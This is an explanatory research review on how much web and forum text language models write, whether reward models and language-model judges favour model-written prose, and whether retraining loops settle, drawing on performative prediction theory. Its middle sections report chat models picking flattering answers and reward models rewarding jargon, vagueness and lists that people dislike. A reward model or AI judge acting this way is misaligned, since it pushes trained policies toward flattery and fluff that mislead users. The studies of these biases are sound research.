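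In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) also found little machine-written text on Reddit. They examined 9 million long comments in 51 communities from 2022 to 2024 and counted only those their detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. Most monthly shares were low, with peaks such as 6.3% in r/askscience in July 2023. They chose a strict threshold deliberately, and relaxing it to 95% doubled the estimate.

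They also compared votes on machine-written and human comments. Scores did not consistently differ in 76 of 102 combinations of community and month, and machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. One of the 25 was a month in r/ExplainLikeImFive, whose popular posts serve as examples of good text for DCLM's quality filter. The comparison did not account for topic or author. On Medium, a blogging site, Sun and colleagues found that posts that looked human got more likes, so whether votes favor machine-written or human text may depend on the site.

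A later comparison, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), covers 223,775 comments. Machine-like text rose no faster in communities where people seek information than in others. The comparison doesn't estimate what share of comments language models wrote, and it would not detect a rise common to all communities.

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers five days after the chatbot's release, and many of its sister sites on Stack Exchange followed. According to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026), such answers kept appearing after the bans, but significantly less often than on sites without a ban. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracks 56 words that language models favour across 3.8 million answers, up to March 2024. Use of these words rose, and it still rose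 by 10% when "ensure", the most frequent, was excluded. People can pick up these words from chatbots and use them in their own writing, so the increase can't be used to calculate the share of answers that language models wrote.

Except for Quora, the voting sites seem to have held less model-written text than the open web, at least until 2024. The fair comparison is with the web at that time, not in August 2026. Projected backward, the growth rates from Visokay and colleagues put the model-written share of all pages at about 11% in January 2025. Votes cast since then may come from threads with much more model-written text.

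### What gets through the filters

Developers discard most of what they crawl. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, simple rules removed 76% of the Common Crawl pool. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested the filters of two widely used corpora, FineWeb and C4, on pages that had passed a language check. FineWeb's filters kept 33.2% of the pages, and C4's kept 46.8%.

These rates are for pages of all kinds. If model-written pages made up 24% of the total before filtering, their share afterwards would be 39% if they passed the filter twice as often as other pages, and 14% if they passed half as often.

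Quality filters could remove model-written text or favour it. Filters remove repetitive text, and La Cava and colleagues found machine-written comments more repetitive than human ones. But DCLM's classifier learned to recognise good text partly from synthetic instructions. The developers of *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French language models, mixed benchmark questions into a collection of documents and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier ranked the questions near the top most consistently. It evidently gives high scores to text that resembles its good examples, so model-written web pages may also score highly, though the experiment didn't test that.

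The age of a corpus also matters, because older snapshots dilute the new text. Outsiders can't work out the mix for most commercial models, since developers' reports on recent models generally omit what the training data contained (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026, *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*).

### Rewards and human editing

Most model-written text on the web probably comes from popular chatbots trained on a reward. But chatbots also keep patterns from pretraining, and nobody has measured how much of the wording on these pages comes from pretraining and how much from reward training.

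Changes in writing style on the web don't show whether rewards used in training contributed to them. Bestvater and colleagues report that em dashes have become about twice as frequent on the web since 2023, and that the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" has nearly tripled. They trace such habits to kinds of writing that are over-represented in training data, such as journalism, but a reward could have strengthened the same habits. La Cava and colleagues suggest a more direct link to rewards, attributing the warmth and praise in machine-written comments to training on human preferences, but they did not test this explanation.

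The extent of human editing is just as unclear. Visokay and colleagues count generated and edited pages together. Open Pangram flagged 94% of a set of texts that people had written with a language model's help, and at least a quarter of the documents in which the model's share was under a quarter, so some flagged pages may be mostly human work. Graphite's detectors labelled few articles as mixed (1.9% for one and 6.4% for another), but Graphite did not test the detectors on drafts that a model wrote and a person revised.

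So the 24% can't be used as the value of η, the synthetic share, which counts only curated model output in the training data. The feedback loop also depends on whether a person or a chatbot did the editing. A person who cuts a stock phrase from a chatbot's draft keeps it out of the next corpus, while a chatbot that polishes a person's draft may add it.

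## Do reward models favour text that models wrote?

Reward models learn to favour model-written text when it is more common among the chosen texts than among the rejected ones. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise formula for this. The paper studies image captions, but the formula applies to any kind of text.

### The ideal score is a density ratio

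Let P(y) be the probability of text y among the chosen texts and Q(y) its probability among the rejected ones, and suppose that each pair combines independent draws from the two pools. Two texts, A and B, can then meet in two ways. A is the chosen text with probability P(A) × Q(B), and B is the chosen text with probability P(B) × Q(A). The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability matches how often each case occurs:

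σ(s(A) − s(B)) = P(A)Q(B) / (P(A)Q(B) + P(B)Q(A))

Solving this for the scores gives, apart from a scaling factor,

s(y) = log(P(y) / Q(y)) + a constant

This is the logarithm of a density ratio, the quantity POLAR's designers based their argument on. If 2% of the chosen texts and 1% of the rejected texts contain a stock phrase, a text with the phrase scores about 0.70 higher than an otherwise similar text without it, whether or not the phrase is useful to a reader.

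The formula describes an ideal scorer, which has unlimited data and can give any text any score. It also assumes that any text found in one pool can occur in the other. Real reward models only approximate this ideal, so the formula predicts the direction of a bias better than its size. It also applies to quality filters, because an ordinary classifier trained on two pools of equal size has the same ideal score.

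### Three ways to build the pairs

What follows is a derivation made here, not a result from Li and colleagues' paper. Suppose a scorer can tell whether a text reads as model-written or as human, and the two kinds of text are otherwise alike. Let a be the model-written share of the chosen texts and b the model-written share of the rejected texts. A model-written text then scores log(a/b) and a human one scores log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The difference is the bonus for model-written text:

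bonus = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))

The bonus is positive when the chosen pool has the larger share, negative when the rejected pool does, and zero when the shares are equal. The table uses 24% as the model-written share of the web.

| Chosen texts | Rejected texts | a | b | Bonus | Predicted chance that a model-written text beats a human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Web | 24% | 24% | 0 | 50% |
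| Mostly model-written | Web | 95% | 24% | +4.10 | 98% |
| Half model-written | Web | 50% | 24% | +1.15 | 76% |
| Slightly more model-written than the web | Web | 30% | 24% | +0.31 | 58% |
| Web | The policy's own output | 24% | 95% | −4.10 | 2% |

The 95% in the second row is the share of the good examples for IBM's GneissWeb filter that Mixtral wrote. The last row assumes that one in twenty of the policy's outputs passes for human writing. If none did, the formula would give no finite answer, since the scorer could keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between its scores for human writing and for the policy's outputs. In practice, a penalty on large scores or large parameters prevents this.

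In the two middle rows, the bonus shrinks as the pools become more alike. The bonus from a filter like GneissWeb's also shrinks as language models write more of the web. With 95% of the good examples model-written, the bonus would be 7.5 if language models wrote 1% of the web, and 2.9 if they wrote half of it.

Training a policy on these bonuses changes how often it produces model-sounding text. In the second row, with a KL penalty of strength β = 1, training multiplies the odds of such text by e^4.10, or about 60. A policy that starts out writing like the web, with 24% of its texts sounding model-written, ends at 95%, the same share as in the chosen pool. With β = 0.5 it exceeds that share and ends at 99.9%. In the last row the effect is reversed, and a policy that starts at 95% ends at 24% with β = 1 and at 0.5% with β = 0.5.

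### What cancels when both sides come from the same web

The zero in the first row is an average over prompts. In Fan and colleagues' method of comparing continuations, the scorer's input also includes the beginning of the page, so the bonus for model-written text can depend on whether a model or a human wrote that beginning. Suppose 90% of model-written beginnings have model-written continuations. For the overall share of model-written text to stay at 24%, about 3% of human-written beginnings must have model-written continuations. The bonus is then +3.35 after a model-written beginning and −2.27 after a human-written one.

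A policy would therefore earn reward for sounding human if it practises on questions written by people, and for sounding like a model if it practises on synthetic questions. Both effects weaken when the false continuation comes from the same page as the true one, because the same author usually wrote both.

A reward model can still learn to score texts by authorship when the chosen and rejected texts contain equal shares of model-written text overall. Li and colleagues show the equivalent problem for length, using chosen and rejected pools with the same proportions of long and short texts. For one kind of content, 80% of the chosen texts and 20% of the rejected texts have a given length, and for the other kind the figures are reversed. The ideal score then depends strongly on length for both kinds, but in opposite directions. The same could happen with authorship if, for example, the chosen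 texts about cookery were mostly model-written and the rejected ones mostly human, and the reverse were true for other subjects.

When the chosen and rejected pools are alike, the cancellation that removes authorship from the reward can also remove qualities a developer would want to keep, such as accuracy. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the same fraction of captions is correct for every topic. If the rejected captions are captions of other images, they are correct as often as the chosen ones. The ideal score therefore doesn't depend on accuracy, only on whether the caption's topic fits the image.

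Li and colleagues avoid this problem by editing the chosen text to make the rejected one. In a caption such as "two brown horses beside a red fence", they change "red" to "blue", which alters a fact but keeps the author, length and style the same. If 80% of the original captions are correct and each edit switches a caption between correct and incorrect, the ideal score is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher for the correct version than for the incorrect one.

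Careful pairing does not make a trained scorer neutral. In about two thirds of these edited pairs, the two captions had the same length, yet the scores still depended on length. The correlation between score and length was −0.57 for a scorer built on a 2-billion-parameter model and +0.44 for one built on an 8-billion-parameter model, though the pairs were built by the same method. If the pairs don't teach a scorer how to treat length, the underlying model can lead it to favour either longer or shorter captions, and it could likewise lead it to favour either human or AI authorship.

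### A scorer that learned to tell people from its policy

Li and colleagues trained a scorer to prefer web text over a policy's own output. For each image, the chosen caption was written by a human and the rejected caption came from the policy. On Multimodal RewardBench, a collection of paired answers about images in which one is known to be better, the scorer picked the better answer 36.0% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

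The scorer also did harm when it selected captions. The policy wrote 16 captions for each image and the scorer chose one. In all four combinations of policy and image set, the scorer's choices mentioned an object that was not in the picture more often than random choices did (41% to 43% of the time, compared with 37% to 41%).

Li and colleagues argue that the scorer had learned to tell human writing from model writing. Models wrote both answers in each benchmark pair, so this skill didn't help, and the answer that looked more human was more often the worse one. A control supports part of this explanation by showing that model-written text didn't lower the score when it was on both sides of a pair. A scorer trained on pairs of the policy's own caption (chosen) and an edited copy of it (rejected) reached 68.9%, the same as a scorer trained on edited web captions.

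The test does not show which difference between human and model captions the scorer used. The captions can differ in length and style as well as in who wrote them, and the formula predicts that a reward learns all of these differences. Li and colleagues also did not vary the proportions of human and model text, so the experiment supports the sign in the table's last row but provides little evidence about the sizes in the other rows.

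### Reward models and their relatives

A reward model may favour text like that written by the language model it was trained from. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested for this preference in an appendix to their benchmark paper, *RewardBench 2*. They collected answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, then had many reward models rank the eight answers to each prompt. The reward models were trained from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, or Tülu, a further-trained version of Llama.

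Some of the eight language models write better answers than others, so a high rank alone doesn't show bias. Malik and colleagues therefore compared how different reward models ranked the same answers. Reward models that started from Tülu ranked Tülu's answers higher than the Llama and Qwen reward models did, and those two groups also favoured answers from their own model families. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it appeared whichever preference data the researchers used for training.

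The preference data added to the effect. Reward models trained on Tülu's preference data ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on another collection did. Tülu's data included answers written by an earlier Tülu model, so the reward models trained on it had learned partly from a related model's text. This is a small part of the loop's fourth step, although the experiment did not test whether the effect carried over to another policy.

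Developers also have a practical reason to use reward models related to the policy they are training. Malik and colleagues trained a Tülu policy that initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A Llama-based reward model scored 72.9 on their benchmark but raised the policy's average only to 54.5. A Tülu-based one scored 55.6 on the benchmark and raised the average to 60.7. The reward models that work best for training a policy may therefore be the ones that favour its style.

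Models wrote all the answers in this experiment, so it measures whether a reward model favours some models' answers over others', but not whether a reward model would put a model's answer above a person's.

### A taste that models share

Experiments with language models as judges do compare human text with model text. They matter for reward models because language models now label much of the data that reward models train on. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, borrowed a design from studies of job discrimination, in which employers see identical applications under different names. They took products from a shopping site, reduced each human description to a list of features, and had a language model write a new description from the list. In separate prompts, they presented the two descriptions of each product as if they were for different products and asked language models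 which one to recommend.

In the study's final version, the same five language models both wrote and judged product descriptions, scientific abstracts and film summaries. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the study's results from the public records of 21,828 valid choices. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models chose GPT-3.5's descriptions between 55% and 76% of the time, and people chose them 29% of the time.

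If GPT-4 just wrote better advertisements, people should have noticed, so the gap suggests that something in model prose appeals specifically to models. The case is weaker for the abstracts, because people in the first version of the study preferred GPT-4's 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues accept that GPT-4 may just write better abstracts. The human judges in that version were a small group of research assistants, not shoppers or scientists choosing for themselves.

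The models' figures may even be too low. Many judges tend to pick the first text, or the second, because of its position. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so this tendency favours neither author, but it still pulls the result towards 50%. Laurito and colleagues give an example of a judge that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the remaining cases picks the model-written text 90% of the time. Overall, it picks the model-written text only 58% of the time.

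Żatuchin tested whether models favour their own writing over other models' writing. He compared models' judgements of their own text with all other judgements, after adjusting for how popular each writer was and how much each judge favoured model text in general. For products, judges chose their own model's descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' 77.5%. Across all three kinds of text, the extra preference for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which could easily be chance.

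A premium of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but one of two or three points can't be ruled out. This fits the slight lean that Malik and colleagues found, though ranks and percentages are not directly comparable and chat models are not reward models. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the question bears on its business. Anyone can recompute his figures from the public counts.

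Models may share a preference for model-written text because it is familiar to them. According to Żatuchin's review of earlier research, Wataoka and colleagues found that language models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own output is predictable to it, and so, presumably, is the output of other models with similar training. The same review describes a test of 20 model judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine scored their own lower. This suggests that self-preference is a weak and uneven part of the explanation.

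### When a model with this taste labels the pairs

When the judge is a language model, its preference for model-written text biases the reward model even if both texts in each pair come from the same web. Suppose a language model compares random pairs of web pages and picks the better one, as GPT-4.1-mini did for Edu-QuRating. For pairs with one human-written and one model-written page, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the reward bonus for model-written text equals the log odds that the judge picks the model's page. A judge that picks it 77% of the time produces a bonus of 1.2, and one that picks it 95% of the time produces a bonus of 2.9. Human judges, who choose it 36% of the time, would produce a penalty of 0.6.

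These figures extrapolate from product descriptions to other pages, so they don't deserve much confidence. They also cover only pairs in which a human wrote one text and a model wrote the other. When models wrote both texts, as in many preference datasets, a general preference for model prose doesn't favour either one, so what matters is which habits of model prose the judge favours most.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness

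Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five such habits: length, lists, technical jargon, flattery of the user, and vague claims. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one habit while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Because rewriting changes a text in other ways too, they had GPT-4o rewrite the result back to a plain version and compared the two rewrites. Four reward models and three commercial chat models judged the pairs, and people judged 100 pairs for each habit.

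The reward models preferred the answer with the stronger habit in more than 60% of cases. For lists they did so in 89.5% of cases, but people liked the lists nearly as much, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across all five habits, they disagreed on 39.4% of the pairs. The chat models had a different weakness and chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

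Part of the cause was in the training data. All four reward models had learned from the same collection of preference pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of those pairs. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Even an imbalance as small as the one for jargon can change a policy a lot. If nothing else distinguished the answers, the Bradley–Terry loss would turn 54.4% into a bonus of only 0.18, but a policy trained with a weak penalty (β = 0.1) would still multiply its odds of using jargon by nearly six. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a habit and a strong reward model's choice averaged +0.36, while for people it was −0.12, a mild dislike.

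Changing the training pairs changed the reward, as the density-ratio formula predicts. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer had been edited to include one of the habits, then trained the reward models further. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about four points for flattery and five for lists, which the models had not favoured too strongly before this training.

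GPT-4o wrote both versions of every answer, so this experiment includes no human text. It shows that reward models favour certain traits common in chatbots' writing. Any web page with those traits would score higher, including a long, vague, jargon-filled page that a person wrote.

### Literary style and the effect of a label

Haverals and Martin (2026) found a much weaker preference for model-written text in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, a study of literary style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of these styles, and judges chose whether Queneau's passage, in English translation, or GPT-4's better matched each style.

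| What the judges saw | 13 language models chose GPT-4's passage | People chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| No information about authors | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Without labels, the models showed no preference, and people slightly favoured GPT-4. In a larger second experiment, 14 language models judged passages written by all 14, again paired with Queneau's. Without labels, they chose the model-written passage 54.5% of the time, a real preference but a small one compared with those for product descriptions.

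The two sets of results are compatible. A shop's product description is easier to beat than a celebrated stylist's prose, and the judges were assessing how well text fit a style instead of choosing which product to buy. Queneau's book may also have been in the models' training data. The studies suggest that a model's preference for model-written text depends on the kind of writing and on the human text it competes with, so no single estimate of that preference will apply to the whole web.

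The labels had a far larger effect, and the models favoured text credited to a person. Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 for human judges. In one exercise that bans the letter "e", GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose that version 28.9% of the time when it was credited to GPT-4 and 63.9% of the time when it was credited to a human. The pattern held when Haverals and Martin replaced Queneau's name with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

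Crawled pages usually carry no label saying whether a person or a model wrote them, so the results without labels are the better guide to how a language model would judge them. The same model might still give a higher mark to a page that names a person as its author, whether or not that is true.

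## When does retraining on data that a model has changed settle down?

A reward model's preference for some habit of writing may level off after a few rounds of the loop or keep growing. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the theory of the same name, which gives conditions under which the preference levels off. The paper's main example is a bank whose loan applicants adapt to its credit-scoring model, so the theory needs some translation before it applies to reward models.

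### The data as a function of the model

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model a developer picks. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data distribution with a function, D. After someone deploys a model with parameters w, the new data have the distribution D(w). For a reward model, D(w) is the distribution of chosen and rejected texts after a developer has trained a policy on the reward and the policy's text has entered the corpus. D does not specify how the policy learns or who publishes its text.

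Write ℓ(z; w) for the loss of model w on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(w) = average of ℓ(z; w) over z drawn from D(w)

The parameters appear twice, because they affect both the predictions and the data. Retraining ignores their effect on the data. In each round, the developer collects data produced by the current model, w_t, and fits the next model to them as if they were fixed:

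w_(t+1) = the w that minimises the average of ℓ(z; w) over z drawn from D(w_t)

A performatively stable model is one that this procedure leaves unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which the two differ.

### A coin that responds to forecasts

A forecaster predicts the toss of a biased coin after seeing a signal x, which is either +1 or −1. The model's forecast for the probability of heads is ½ + wx. The true probability is

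½ + μx + εwx

Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε measures how much the forecast adds to it. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, and start with w = 0, which means always forecasting 50%. When the signal is +1, the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so retraining gives w = 0.1. The new forecast of 60% raises the true probability to 62.5%, so the next round gives w = 0.125, and the one after that gives 0.131. Each round computes μ + εw from the previous w, and the sequence settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.133, where the forecast and the true probability of heads are both 63.3%.

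The optimal model has w = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2. It forecasts a 70% chance of heads, but the coin lands heads only 65% of the time. Its average loss is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.230 against 0.232), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided, which makes it easier to predict. A developer who retrained this model would see 65% heads and reduce w to 0.15, so the optimal model is not stable.

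Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk: learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means changing the data. Moving from w = 0.133 to w = 0.2 lowers the risk entirely through steering. It raises the loss on the existing coin by 0.0044, but the resulting change in the coin lowers the loss by 0.0067.

It is misleading to call a reward model "optimal" because it minimizes performative risk. The Bradley–Terry loss is low when chosen and rejected texts are easy to tell apart. A reward model could therefore lower its performative risk by leading policies to put a stock phrase into texts that later count as chosen, even if the phrase made the texts no better.

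Stability is easier to check than optimality. A developer can refit the reward model to the current corpus and see whether the model changes. Checking optimality would require knowing what the corpus would look like under every other reward model.

### Why each round shrinks the distance

The convergence theorem depends on three quantities. The first is the sensitivity, ε:

W₁(D(w), D(v)) ≤ ε‖w − v‖

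The right-hand side is ε times the distance between two models' parameters. W₁ is the earth mover's distance between the two data distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the coin example, raising w by 0.1 changes the outcome of 2.5% of tosses, so W₁ is 0.025.

Smoothness, L, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If a data point moves by one unit, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most L, and the same limit applies when the parameters move by one unit. (Perdomo and colleagues write β for this quantity, but β already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.)

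Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. For every data point and every pair of models,

ℓ(z; w) ≥ ℓ(z; v) + ∇ℓ(z; v)·(w − v) + (γ/2)‖w − v‖²

The first two terms on the right describe a line or plane that touches the loss at v. The last term means that the loss must rise above it at least as fast as a bowl of curvature γ. A bowl has a single lowest point, and a larger γ makes its sides steeper.

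Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/L, there is exactly one stable model, w*, and retraining approaches it from any starting point:

‖w_t − w*‖ ≤ (εL/γ)^t × ‖w_0 − w*‖

To see why, suppose two models, w and v, are a distance d apart, and one round of retraining produces G(w) from w and G(v) from v.

1. Sensitivity means that the data from w and the data from v differ by at most εd.
2. Smoothness means that, at any given model, the slopes of the average loss on these two datasets differ by at most Lεd.
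3. G(v) is the best fit to v's data, so the slope there is zero on v's data and at most Lεd on w's data.
4. Strong convexity means that at a distance r from G(w), the slope on w's data is at least γr. If r is the distance between G(w) and G(v), then γr ≤ Lεd.

So r is at most (εL/γ)d. When v is the stable model, retraining does not change it, so each round multiplies the other model's distance from it by at most εL/γ. In the coin example the factor is 0.25, and the successive distances are 0.133, 0.033, 0.008 and 0.002.

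The factor also determines how long settling takes. A factor of 0.25 removes 99% of the initial distance in four rounds, but a factor of 0.9 takes 44. If a round takes a week inside a laboratory, 44 rounds take less than a year. If each round takes a year because it depends on new web text, a loop that is certain to settle could still be changing decades later.

### Loops that run away or swing back and forth

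Another of the paper's examples shows what happens when the condition fails. Let w be the bonus that a reward model gives to some trait, and suppose that the next dataset supports a bonus of

1 + a × w

The 1 is the bonus that the data would support if the reward had no influence on them, and a is the strength of the response. With squared-error loss, retraining sets the new w equal to this value. The sensitivity is the absolute value of a, and γ/L is 1. Perdomo and colleagues consider positive responses. A negative response could arise if people tired of the trait and began to choose against it.

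| Response a | Bonus in rounds 0 to 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Drifts upwards for ever |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | Grows faster and faster |
| −1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63 | Swings more and more widely around 0.4 |

When a = 1.5, a stable model exists at w = −2, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there. When a = 1, no stable model exists.

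A loop can also fail to settle because the data change abruptly. Suppose w lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if w is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points to a real jump of this kind in Wisconsin's public schools, where a pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff becomes markedly more likely to graduate. Schools often give extra help to pupils below such a cutoff. Quality filters for web text also have cutoffs, but the overall mix of text may still change smoothly when millions of pages are spread across the range of scores.

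Convexity without the bowl shape does not guarantee that retraining settles down. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a straight-line loss in which retraining jumps between −1 and 1 however small ε is. When the loss is flat or straight, a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one end of the permitted range to the other.

When the loss is strongly convex, they can also limit the gap between a stable model and an optimal one:

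‖w_optimal − w_stable‖ ≤ 2Kε/γ

K is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. For the coin, with w between 0 and 1 and only the outcome changing, K = 2 and γ = 2, so the gap is at most 0.5. The actual gap is 0.067. The bound is not very informative when the model strongly influences its data. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that stable and optimal models can be far apart even for simple responses.

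### How well reward models fit the assumptions

The KL penalty is one of the things that determine a reward model's sensitivity. The weaker the penalty, the more a small bonus changes the policy's text, and so the more sensitive the data are to the reward. (This treats each policy as starting afresh from the same reference model, so that only the reward carries over between rounds.)

Strong convexity is a harder condition to meet. Reward models are neural networks, and their loss is not convex in their weights. For example, swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every score the same. Averaging the two sets of weights usually gives different scores and a higher loss, whereas if the loss were strongly convex, the average would always have a lower loss than either set. Distance between weights is also a poor measure of a model's influence,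 because two networks with very different weights can give identical scores and so have the same effect on the web.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid both problems by measuring distances between predictions. Their loss has to be strongly convex only in the model's output, which is true of squared error whatever the network looks like inside. They prove that retraining settles if

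√(Cε) × M/γ < 1

M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to a prediction, and γ is now the loss's curvature with respect to the prediction. C limits how much rarer any kind of input can become when the model is used. With C = 2, for example, no kind of input becomes less than half as common as before.

In exchange, they need a stricter definition of sensitivity. They measure the change in the data with the χ² divergence, which adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the probability under the reference distribution. The divergence is infinite if using one model produces data that would be impossible under another. Language models give almost any text some probability, so the divergence may be finite in principle, but a policy can make a phrase thousands of times more common, which makes the sensitivity ε very large.

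The condition is strict for a reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss is not strongly convex, even as a function of the scores, because raising both scores by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Fan and colleagues added a term to keep scores near zero, which makes the loss strongly convex in the scores. With their weight of 0.01, the curvature γ is 0.02. The slope M is about 1.4 for a pair that the model badly misranks, so Cε must be below about 0.0002 to meet the condition.

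This condition allows a reward model almost no influence over its training data. Suppose two reward models differ by one point in one score of every pair. The condition then requires the χ² divergence between their datasets to be at most 0.0002. Moving the share of texts with some trait from 24% to 25% exceeds that limit, with a divergence of 0.00055. A loop that breaks the condition may still settle, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

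The theorem's main version also assumes that any average of two permitted prediction rules is itself permitted, which is not true of a network of fixed size. For real networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result, for squared error only, that retraining ends up near the stable predictions. They tested it on credit data with a network that had only six hidden units, and the loop settled where the theory predicts.

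A reward model comes closer to meeting the original theorem's conditions if the developer freezes the language model and trains only the final scoring layer. The score is then a weighted sum of fixed features, and the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the weights. It isn't strongly convex, because its curvature approaches zero as the gap between the scores grows. The curvature with respect to the gap is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.007 when they are five points apart. Adding a penalty of (γ/2)‖w‖² on the weights makes the loss strongly convex, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere.

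Perdomo and colleagues did the same in simulations on 18,357 loan records. They used logistic regression, whose loss is closely related to the Bradley–Terry loss. Their penalty gave γ = 0.054, and L was at least 2, so the theorem covered only values of ε below about 0.027. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. A version that took one small training step per round also settled for small ε, although none of the values they tried met the theoretical condition for that version. The conditions therefore seem cautious, at least for this kind of data.

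A stronger weight penalty would widen the range in which a reward loop is sure to settle, but it would also shrink the differences between scores, including those that reflect quality. Developers also usually train the whole network instead of keeping it frozen, and they often build the next reward model on a newer language model, whose features have different meanings. The theorem requires comparing the weights from one round with those from the next, which is then not possible.

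The main theorem assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution D(w). With a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues can guarantee only that retraining ends up close to the stable model, and only if ε is below half the usual limit. The number of examples their proof requires in each round also grows exponentially with the number of features in the data, so the requirement can't realistically be met for text, which takes hundreds or thousands of numbers to describe.

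### A web that keeps its old pages

The original theory also assumes that D(w) depends only on the latest model. This is reasonable for traffic, which adjusts within hours, but less so for web pages, which can stay online for years. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. They look for a stable pair of dataset and model, in which the dataset stops changing while the model is in use and the model is the best fit to that dataset.

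One of their cases resembles a web on which old pages gradually give way to new ones. In each round, a fraction δ of the data responds to the current model and the rest stays as it was:

new data = (1 − δ) × old data + δ × D(w)

In the bonus example, each round multiplies the distance from the stable bonus by a if all the data are new, and by 1 − δ(1 − a) if only a fraction δ is new.

| Response a | Factor when all text is new | Factor when a fifth of the text is new |
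|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5: settles | 0.9: settles slowly |
| 1.5 | 1.5: runs away | 1.1: runs away slowly |
| −1.5 | −1.5: swings ever more widely | 0.5: settles |

Old pages can therefore stop a loop from overcorrecting, but they only slow down one that amplifies a preference. This could mislead an observer, because in the early rounds a slowly diverging loop looks much like a slowly settling one. The stable bonus is the same in both columns, so old pages that the loop has already shaped don't move the reward back towards the bonus it would have had without feedback.

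History can also make a loop less stable. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the old data add to the response instead of diluting it. The next value is 1 + ε × (old data) + ε × w, and since retraining has just set w equal to the old data, the response counts twice. With ε = 0.6, a loop without memory settles at 2.5, while the loop with memory grows by a factor of about 1.2 per round. The loop with memory settles only if ε is below ½, whereas the one without memory settles if ε is below 1. Something similar might happen if people copied phrases from existing pages while chatbots added more of them.

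Brown and colleagues also consider a case where several groups respond at different speeds, so that the first reacts to the current model, the next to the previous model, and so on. The web probably behaves a little like this, since some sites use the newest chatbots and others use older ones. A developer could keep using the current model until every group has caught up with it, then retrain. They find that this takes about as long overall as retraining every round, but the model is retrained fewer times.

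### Retraining on older datasets as well as the newest

Developers can also add memory to the process by keeping old datasets. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) study retraining on weighted mixtures of all the datasets collected so far. They start from the prediction-based setting of Mofakhami and colleagues and adjust its definition of sensitivity, which removes C from the condition. With this definition, retraining on the newest dataset alone is guaranteed to settle if √ε × M/γ is below 1, and they show that no better guarantee is possible under the same assumptions.

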